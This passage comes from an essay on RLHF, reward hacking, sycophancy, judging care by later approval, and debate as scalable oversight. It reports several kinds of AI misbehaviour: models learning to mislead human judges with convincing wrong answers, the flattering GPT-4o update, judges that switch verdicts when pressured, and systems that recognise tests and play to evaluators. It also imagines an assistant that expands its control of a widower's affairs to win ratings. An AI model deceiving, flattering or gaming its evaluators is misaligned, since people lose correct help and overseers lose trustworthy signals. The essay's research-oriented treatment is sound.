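Suspicion therefore shifts the problem without removing it. A better remedy is to account mathematically for what the rater cannot see, so that the reward model treats a choice as evidence of what the rater believed had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters, and in three of four cases it produced the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had not. But it requires knowing what each rater believes about what they cannot see. Even then, the choices may not contain enough information. Since a success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden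 an error, no number of choices can reveal how much the rater would mind the agent hiding errors.

### Wrong answers that convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronics then judged the answers without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests.

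RLHF raised approval in every case but hardly changed the share of correct answers. Wen and colleagues also compared how often people approved of wrong answers before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
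| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's work had become harder to judge, though the judges put in as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed readers that something was wrong. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and any evidence it invented was more believable. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so students relied on running tests instead of reading the code, and some of these programs passed every test the students wrote.

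Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had tested programs in much the same way. When they trained a model on true correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. They also tried a method that can detect deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly from a model's internal activity, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. This was only one method, but a developer who looked only for signs of intent might have missed the problem.

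The study has serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the researchers had cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not an answer for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

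They then used a newer model, gave the full passages to both it and the general reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again, accuracy was barely above chance, although it no longer fell as the scores went up. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the other two versions. They found a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where the researchers had cut short about a third of the problems. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

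Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much normal RLHF misleads people, and their critics expect the true effect to be much smaller. The corrected run is good evidence that training on approval improves the work when the judge has the facts. Neither study tests the situation a very capable AI system would create, where the system has the whole passage and the judge doesn't. In the flawed runs, neither the model nor the judge had the whole passage, so the model could not have learned to answer correctly even if the judge had rewarded correct answers.

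Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on the reactions of users, who differ in important ways from paid raters.

### Agreement as a source of reward

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

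OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered it useful because a thumbs down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, so the ratings could not reflect what later happened to people who followed the advice.

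Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a system trained to please users will probably please the users who test it.

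Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when training has this effect. They consider requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting answers, where an answer's weight is exp(β × score). When training is gentle (small β), this means that agreeing answers have the higher average score.

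Suppose a system agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%. If corrections score one point more instead, the same training lowers agreement to 14%. When agreement is rewarded, a system that already corrects the user 99% of the time changes much less, with agreement rising from 1% to just under 3%. Sycophancy therefore grows fastest on questions where the system is unsure, and users are often unsure about those questions too.

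Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to these questions and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased with the number they generated. On questions where corrections scored higher, the same procedure made the answers more truthful. Training on these reward models would therefore have reinforced a large minority of users' mistakes.

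Raters may favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the belief. If sharing the belief matters much, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic systems than strangers would. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. The conjecture is awkward for care ethics, which has good reasons to prefer the response of the person who received the care. A stranger knows less about what the user needed, but is less likely to share the false belief that the answer ought to correct.

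The paper also derives the smallest change that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer. In the example above, the penalty is one point. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with penalties of this kind. But the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know that it is. Developers can check beliefs about trivia or arithmetic, but it would be much harder to check a user's belief about his marriage, and perhaps impossible to check a belief about a question that only the AI system can answer.

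### Choices that raters do not remember

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questions whether raters have settled preferences at all, even for the wrong things, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original version, experimenters asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice, and many confidently described what they liked about a face they had rejected.

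Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of AI answers to compare. After some choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and had to justify it. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 182 of these 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

One participant was shown two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The next page showed the explanation the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

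Many of the others were less thoroughly fooled. In 42 cases (21%), the justification described the swapped answer, as it did here. In 69 cases (34.5%), it described the answer the person had really chosen, as if they remembered it but hadn't noticed that it was missing from the page. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people never objected to a swap but described it in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have stayed silent out of politeness or haste.

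Fifty people are a small sample, and AI models classified the justifications, though Wu had the classification of their content checked by hand. A larger difficulty is that the swaps came after the choice, whereas a normal RLHF project records only the first click. The result therefore suggests that many raters held their preferences too weakly to notice a swap, not that 91% of training labels are wrong. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which is more direct evidence about label quality.

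If people are unreliable judges, a developer might use AI models instead. Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 pairs of answers each. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly and falsely told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

Some of the models that corrected the mistake seem to have done so by rereading their own explanation. When Wu let them state a choice without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every mistake.

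Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another test, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. This doesn't measure an AI judge's usual error rate, because nobody normally argues with its verdicts during training. But the answers it judges can contain persuasive language, and a judge that switches after one sentence of disagreement may be easily influenced by it. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may switch less often.

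In the last experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took about 160,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared, swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs, trained reward models of two sizes, and tested the models on pairs with the original labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, the gap halved when 33% were swapped. The share of pairs ranked correctly, which is the usual measure of a reward model, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

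The Bradley-Terry formula makes this less surprising. If A is two points better than B, people prefer A 88% of the time. Swapping a sixth of the labels lowers A's apparent win rate to 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points. The usual measure misses this change because it records only which answer is ahead, and A still is. Training on the smaller gap still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. Swaps among the pairs that were hardest to tell apart did far more damage than swaps among the easy ones, and raters are presumably least reliable on the hard pairs.

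When half of the labels are swapped, they contain no information. Wu used a reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. The reward model trained on clean labels rated these picks no better than random ones. But the first model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, and it tended to score longer answers higher. The clean reward model only imitates raters, so the experiment shows how a developer can lose track of people's approval, which is a smaller loss than losing track of what is good for them.

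### Principles, tests and high scores

Developers could reply that this describes an outdated method, because they no longer train only on approval. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several factors in its training signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written principles for its models), and whether users like it. Shapira and colleagues also see their results as a reason to use written rules and supervision by AI models, because these need not inherit raters' biases. Debate between AI systems is another possible source of training signals.

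The reply is strongest where a computer can check the work. A confident tone doesn't change a proof checker's result, and a program either passes a test or fails it. Wen and colleagues' model improved when they trained it on every test instead of only the two easiest, and Chandna and colleagues' improved when the reward model could see the passage. Better checks seem to solve the problem for work like this, as long as they cover what people need, which the two easiest tests did not.

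Written principles are harder to rely on, because somebody has to judge whether an answer follows them. A principle against flattery is useful only if the judge can distinguish flattery from deserved praise. If the judge is a person, the original problem remains, because people can mistake one for the other. If the judge is an AI model, it may have learned what counts as flattery partly from people's ratings. Principles can also be outweighed in training. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI already had a principle that discouraged sycophancy and a training signal that restrained it, but a modest change in the mixture of training signals overcame both.

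Christiano is now rather pessimistic about his own method. Field reports that Christiano and Hinton argued in November 2026 that training gives an AI system an incentive to get a high score on whatever task it has, rather than teaching it to help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

The experiments above do not show that any system has adopted high scores as its goal, since selection alone could explain the robot hand and the flattering update. But people's ratings cannot rule out such a goal. A system that aimed to help and one that aimed for high scores would behave alike, and earn the same ratings, wherever raters could recognise good work. They would differ only on work that raters misjudge, where the system that aimed for high scores would get better ratings.

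To tell whether a system is really helping people or only winning their approval, a developer needs tasks where the two diverge and where the developer already knows the right answer. Wen and colleagues' full set of tests served this purpose for their programs. Christiano doubts that such checks will keep working. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A system that recognised a test could work honestly during it and still seek approval the rest of the time.

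Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano expects that fixing the ways systems exploit their scoring, and building better graders, will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent systems under human control. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves, in which case people would have to judge that work too.

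## Judging care after the fact

When a baby screams during a vaccination, the parent doesn't take it as evidence that vaccinating was wrong. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, points out that caring for children often means refusing what they ask for, and asks what reward function (the rule that scores a system's behaviour) such a carer could be pursuing. It can't be the child's approval at the time, because a system trained on that would learn never to refuse. Most parents would say they want the child's approval years later, when the child has seen the consequences.

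### "They will thank me later"

Kittay said in an interview with Potma that parents often don't know what their children want, and defend what they do by telling themselves that the children will thank them later. Her answer was "If they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care." The child's later opinion cannot prove a maternalistic carer wrong, because the carer never doubted that she was right. A carer in Kittay's sense guesses what the child wants and needs from the child's own perspective, and accepts that the guess may be wrong.

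Two mothers may force their daughters through the same hour of piano practice, and both may say that the girls will be grateful one day, though only one would accept a complaint from her grown daughter. The two mothers are hard to tell apart at the time. Engster argues that Kittay's requirement does not even protect people effectively against paternalistic abuse. He prefers an objective standard of good care that adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. Somebody then has to apply the standard, which brings back the difficulties with proxy judges.

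Psychiatrists have tested the defence on adults. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, many believe that patients admitted against their will are grateful afterwards, an idea known as the "Thank you" test. A review cited in the article found that between 33% and 81% of such patients later considered the admission justified or the treatment beneficial. With a range that wide, a psychiatrist can't assume that any particular patient will later approve.

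*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, reports that 847 of 1,353 patients (62.6%) approved of their admission three months later. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). But the researchers interviewed only two-thirds of the patients they had enrolled, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 42%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 75%, if everyone they missed approved. Also, 152 of those interviewed were still in hospital, where patients who wanted to go home had a reason to say they approved.

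People can also accept that care was necessary without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed the hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) had a largely negative view of inpatient treatment, though many acknowledged afterwards that it had been necessary, particularly for their nutrition. Judging this care only by patients' thanks would underrate it. The eating disorder patients' opinion of the nutrition is also unusually useful because hospital staff can compare it with their weight.

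### Consent after the event

Philosophers have mostly discussed later approval as a possible justification for paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin (1972) defined the term roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for their own good. He described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of them, and called this later approval "future-oriented consent". For adults, he relied instead on advance consent. Odysseus's men could refuse his pleas because he had ordered them to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said when he heard the Sirens. Most people give no such order, but Dworkin thought that rational people, knowing their own weaknesses, would agree in advance to some limited protection, much as they buy insurance.

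Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) bases a full theory on actual consent. Under her conditions, as quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person must consent before the interference, or afterwards either consent or be disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), contains the most important exception. Consent does not justify the interference if the carer obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a mistake in logic. Without this exception, a carer could justify any interference by brainwashing the person into consenting.

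In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak thinks later consent doesn't justify an earlier act. He imagines a father who withholds four-year-old Billy's ice cream until he has eaten his vegetables. The father needs to know now whether this is right, and Billy's opinion won't be available for years. Billy may welcome the rule at 20 and resent it at 40, or he may die before he has any opinion, and Husak sees no reason why his death should make the father wrong. Husak also denies that welcoming something is consenting to it. A man whose wife leaves him may later marry someone he loves more and be glad she left, but he did not consent to her leaving.

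Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, accepts that being glad something happened is not the same as consenting to it. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad and still demand a new bag. Chwang holds that consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do after an event as well as before it. He answers most objections to subsequent consent by showing that they apply equally to prior consent. For example, people change their minds before an operation as well as after it, and surgeons still ask them to sign a consent form.

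A carer who wants to improve can leave much of this dispute unsettled, because the cared-for person's later response can guide what the carer does next without settling whether the earlier act was right. Husak says that he is often better placed to judge how something affected his welfare long after it happened. He denies only that this later judgement decides whether the act was permissible. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an extract on interfering with people whose judgement is impaired, treats a later complaint similarly. If you drag a man back from an unsafe bridge and he condemns you for it, you were still right to do it, provided you didn't know that he would object, but you would be wrong to do it again.

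### Approval that the care produced

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who went on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, since the upbringing that injured the boy also taught him to value clowning above nearly everything else.

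Howard uses the story to argue against reasoning that parents find natural: "he'll be glad I did it, so I may do it." A deaf baby's parents can use it to justify refusing cochlear implants, because many deaf adults are glad to be deaf, or to justify choosing them, because a child who grows up with implants may well be glad of them. If the child would be glad either way, the prediction cannot help the parents choose. Howard proposes considering the child's likely attitudes in every relevant future, including those the parents' choice would rule out.

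Without that comparison, the child's later approval may provide no evidence about whether the care was good. If each upbringing teaches its own standards, children may approve equally of good and bad upbringings, however long the carer waits.

The political theorist Jon Elster made a related problem famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we judged harm only by what he wants, keeping the grapes from him would not harm him, but he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. He thought them irrational because they form without the person's awareness, unlike the wants of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less.

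Philosophers including Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), have applied the idea of adaptive preferences to women who seem to accept deprivation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader disagrees with both Elster and Nussbaum in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Khader denies that these preferences must be irrational or unconscious, and that the women have generally stopped wanting what is good for them. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

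Khader also warns outsiders against seeing adaptive preferences everywhere. They may mistake someone's best choice among bad options for what that person really wants. They may overlook a trade-off, as with a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could leave her without income or physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. A carer who dismissed every inconvenient approval as adaptive would be returning to maternalism and using the theory to justify it.

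All preferences have causes, and Pettigrew (2026), in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, proposes a way to tell which causes spoil them. He describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and from society. While looking after the child closely, Holt comes to see games that once looked dull as a way of forming a bond, and would now freely choose a second child. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to the second child would be fully effective, because Holt had the freedom to make up their own mind about parenthood. He contrasts Holt with someone who learned to want nothing for themselves because their family punished them for wanting things, which left them little freedom to make up their own mind. He also contrasts Holt with someone who values only productive work because their education was one-sided and they have never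 met another view, so they had few alternatives to choose between.

### A man who is glad of his assistant

Suppose a 70-year-old widower, whose wife always dealt with the bills and letters, gets an AI assistant to help. At first it drafts letters and he reads them before they go out. It keeps offering to do a little more, and he keeps accepting. Three years later it manages his money, his appointments and most of his messages to his children. His affairs are in order, but he has no idea what he pays for heating, and he panics whenever the service is down. He says, sincerely, that the assistant is the best thing that has happened to him since his wife died.

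One condition for trusting his approval is that he was truthfully informed. The assistant has never lied to him about a bill, but nobody warned him that he would lose what little ability he had to manage alone. Carter's test suggests telling him now. Suppose somebody does and he still approves.

He should also know the alternatives, such as the assistant spending a few months teaching him to pay the bills himself. He can understand that this was possible and still find it hard to imagine, since he has never been able to do it. Howard's comparison is more demanding, because it involves working out what he would have thought if he had learned. If the man who had learned would also have been glad, and rather shocked at the idea of handing everything over, the real man's gladness does not show that he got the better help.

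He could easily have refused on the first day, when he knew very little about what he was accepting. After three years he knows a great deal about it, but refusing would mean unpaid bills.

The last condition is that he would still approve after learning how his approval came about. Suppose the developer trained the assistant on users' ratings, and users rated offers to take over a task higher than offers to teach it. Some people would feel used if they learned this. If he doesn't mind, that is some evidence in the assistant's favour, but the old clown wouldn't have minded either, and he knew who had broken his legs and why.

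The clown's approval fails the condition about refusal, because a small child cannot refuse his father. But vaccinated babies and most schoolchildren could not refuse either, so a strict version of that condition would also rule out the thanks of people who had an excellent upbringing. Approval that meets all four conditions is better evidence than approval that meets none, but it still doesn't prove that the care was good.

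Khader's definition suggests a more direct check, letting him experience the alternative. He could spend two months with an assistant that teaches him, with full service available in an emergency, and then choose. If he went back to the old arrangement, it would be hard to call his preference adaptive. He might go back because his memory is failing, or because he prefers to spend his afternoons with his grandchildren. Kittay's daughter depends on other people for nearly everything, and nobody thinks this makes her care bad. Getting him to agree to the trial would be difficult, since METR found that even professional programmers became unwilling to give up AI for half of their tasks.

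### Ratings after simulated consequences

AI developers can't wait years for each rating, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In standard RLHF, people rate an answer by how well they expect it to turn out, and the answer itself influences that expectation. In RLHS, a user talks to the system and makes a decision, and then a second model, the world model, simulates what happens next. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

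Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of three products, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, while the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. If the product is suitable, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 dollars when 400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

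Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the assistant says that the cheapest one does, and the customer is 90% sure that the assistant is right. The purchase then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, when it is really worth −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. The customer will prefer the lie if they rate the conversation immediately, but the honest answer if they rate it after the television arrives.

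Liang and colleagues trained small models, now old, on about 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger AI model simulating both the customer and the world. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the customers' real scores to below zero, while training with hindsight raised both. The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants rated their assistant after deciding what to do, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

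| Assistant trained with | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Real score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the conversation, but more than a point apart once they had seen the outcome. Even the immediate ratings were significantly correlated with the real scores for the assistant trained with hindsight (RLHS), but not for the one trained with RLHF. The hindsight training also seemed to carry over to unrelated tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44, the RLHF version 0.43 and the RLHS version 0.50.

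The experiment favoured hindsight in several ways. The participants had been given a requirement, so they knew exactly what counted as success, and they were told plainly whether they had achieved it. By contrast, a patient who learns that a blood marker has fallen by a third may have no idea whether this is good. The consequences also appeared at once and affected only the buyer. Even so, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone wrongly told that no product was suitable would never have found out.

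The simulated outcomes also have to be reliable. Liang and colleagues keep the assistant's words out of the world model's prompt so that those words cannot directly improve the simulated outcome. They argue that the world model's mistakes therefore give the assistant no incentive to deceive. That seems right, but a consistent mistake can still train the assistant to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly predicts that a supplement will cure insomnia, an assistant that recommends it will earn good ratings while the mistake lasts. The researchers also accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

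Ratings given after real consequences avoid this problem. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect them. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT about holiday destinations and rate the conversation. When a booking confirmation later arrives by email, BITE prompts the person to say whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently. Over two weeks, BITE recorded 182 conversations from eight people, who gave follow-up ratings for 71. Their trust in the answers changed significantly, and mostly fell. They attributed this to checking other sources or seeing how things turned out, not just to the passage of time.

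Eight people are too few to show how users in general revise their opinions, and the result for trust was only just significant (p = 0.045). BITE covers six qualities, and with six independent tests, chance would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also point out that the email doesn't show that the user followed the advice or that the advice caused the outcome.

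Delayed ratings would probably identify the Claude users who regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. They would be much less useful for identifying those who came to believe something false and kept believing it, since these users would interpret later events in light of that belief. The widower's ratings would not fall either, because his bills are paid every month and he grows a little more grateful each time.

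### When waiting does not help

Some acts leave nobody in a position to correct them. Dworkin was especially concerned about decisions that destroy a person's ability to make reasoned choices later, such as taking certain drugs. Other acts remove the people who would have complained. If 100 people have a risky operation, 30 die, and 63 of the 70 survivors are glad they had it, the surgeon will hear approval from 90% of survivors, though only 63% of all the patients survived and were glad. The survivors' opinions may help later patients, but if an act affects everybody at once, there is no later group to benefit. In such cases any check has to come before the act. For suicide, Dworkin suggested an enforced waiting period, which gives the person time to reconsider while leaving the choice open.

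Harm can also be too thinly spread for anyone to notice. Suppose ten million people follow an AI system's advice on diet, and it raises their risk of an illness from 1% to 1.1%. About 110,000 of them fall ill instead of 100,000. None of the 110,000 can tell whether the advice was to blame, and the other 9.89 million have no illness to report. Researchers could detect the extra 10,000 cases by comparing these people with similar people who had not taken the advice, but not if everybody used the same system.

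Other outcomes have too many causes to trace. If a government reforms its schools on an AI system's advice, the pupils will be adults before anyone sees most of the results, and by then the economy, the technology and the government will all have changed. The pupils could say whether they were happy with their education, but not how they would have fared under the old system. Developers release new models every few months, so if the results took 20 years, they would have retired the AI system long before they could judge its advice. They could simulate the 20 years instead, but if the AI system was far more capable than they are, they would have little way of knowing whether the simulation was right.

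## Helping people judge work they could not do

Checking a piece of work is often easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people several minutes with a pencil, but someone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in seconds. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to use this difference to help people correct an AI system without waiting years to see the consequences of its work.

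Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, grouped tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. A system can learn some tasks by imitating people who can do them. People cannot do other tasks, such as the simulated robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, the work has flaws too subtle for the supervisor to notice. The patient whose dentist filled a healthy tooth could not see the flaw and needed somebody to point it out.

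### Critique and task-splitting

The simplest kind of help is a second AI system that criticises the first one's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but they also produced work that was harder to criticise. More capable AI will therefore make checking easier only if the improvement in criticism outweighs the added difficulty.

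The person still has to judge the criticism. If a critic warns a patient that his new drug will interact badly with his heart medicine, the patient may know as little about drug interactions as he did about the drug. Another critic could look for flaws in the warning, but then the patient would have to judge that second criticism too.

Recursive task-splitting breaks a question into smaller ones until a person can answer each one. A councillor who must approve a 300-page plan for a new hospital might first ask whether it has enough beds and whether the city can afford it. If she can't judge the answer about beds, an AI assistant could split that question into how many people will live nearby, how many will fall ill, and how long they will stay in the hospital. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies this idea to training.

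But small errors accumulate. If the plan is good only when all 200 answers are right, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The plan can also fail as a whole even if each part looks right on its own. For example, the chapters on surgery and intensive care might each list enough nurses, but only because both count the same 50.

### A debate, move by move

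In debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Neither has to lie, since both are free to give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who advise the judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers at first because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she concedes and Bob wins. A judge who had stopped the debate after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska because of a passport problem that the express service could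 solve.

The debaters did not discuss beaches or prices. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska. She should therefore open with the best destination she knows. A debate can stay short because it follows only the line of argument that the debaters still dispute.

The theory behind debate is more ambitious than this example. Let q be the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply, and H(q, x, y) the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins a debate of two moves exactly when

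∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means she has some statement x that wins against every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that, with enough turns, a judge who can do only quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checked finished answers would be limited to the problems in NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

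One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers are in a range. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge cannot count them, but can add, and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

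| Range in dispute | Primes according to Alice | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

By the last row, Alice claims that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 9 × 11. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

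With human judges, debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the debaters can see a photograph but the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green and claims it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Bob's lies have to fit more and more facts, and when he runs out of plausible lies, Alice can reveal one pixel to prove her point. The judge needs some evidence, like this pixel, that neither side can fake.

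They also ran an experiment in which the judge and both debaters were programs. The judge had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When it saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar was allowed to switch digits, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

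People may be worse judges than this program. They tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so a debater who defends a popular mistake has an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest training the judges or taking a majority vote, but they think only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob won the dispute about primes because he knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, a debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones. Perhaps only one of these is false, and neither side can find the false one.

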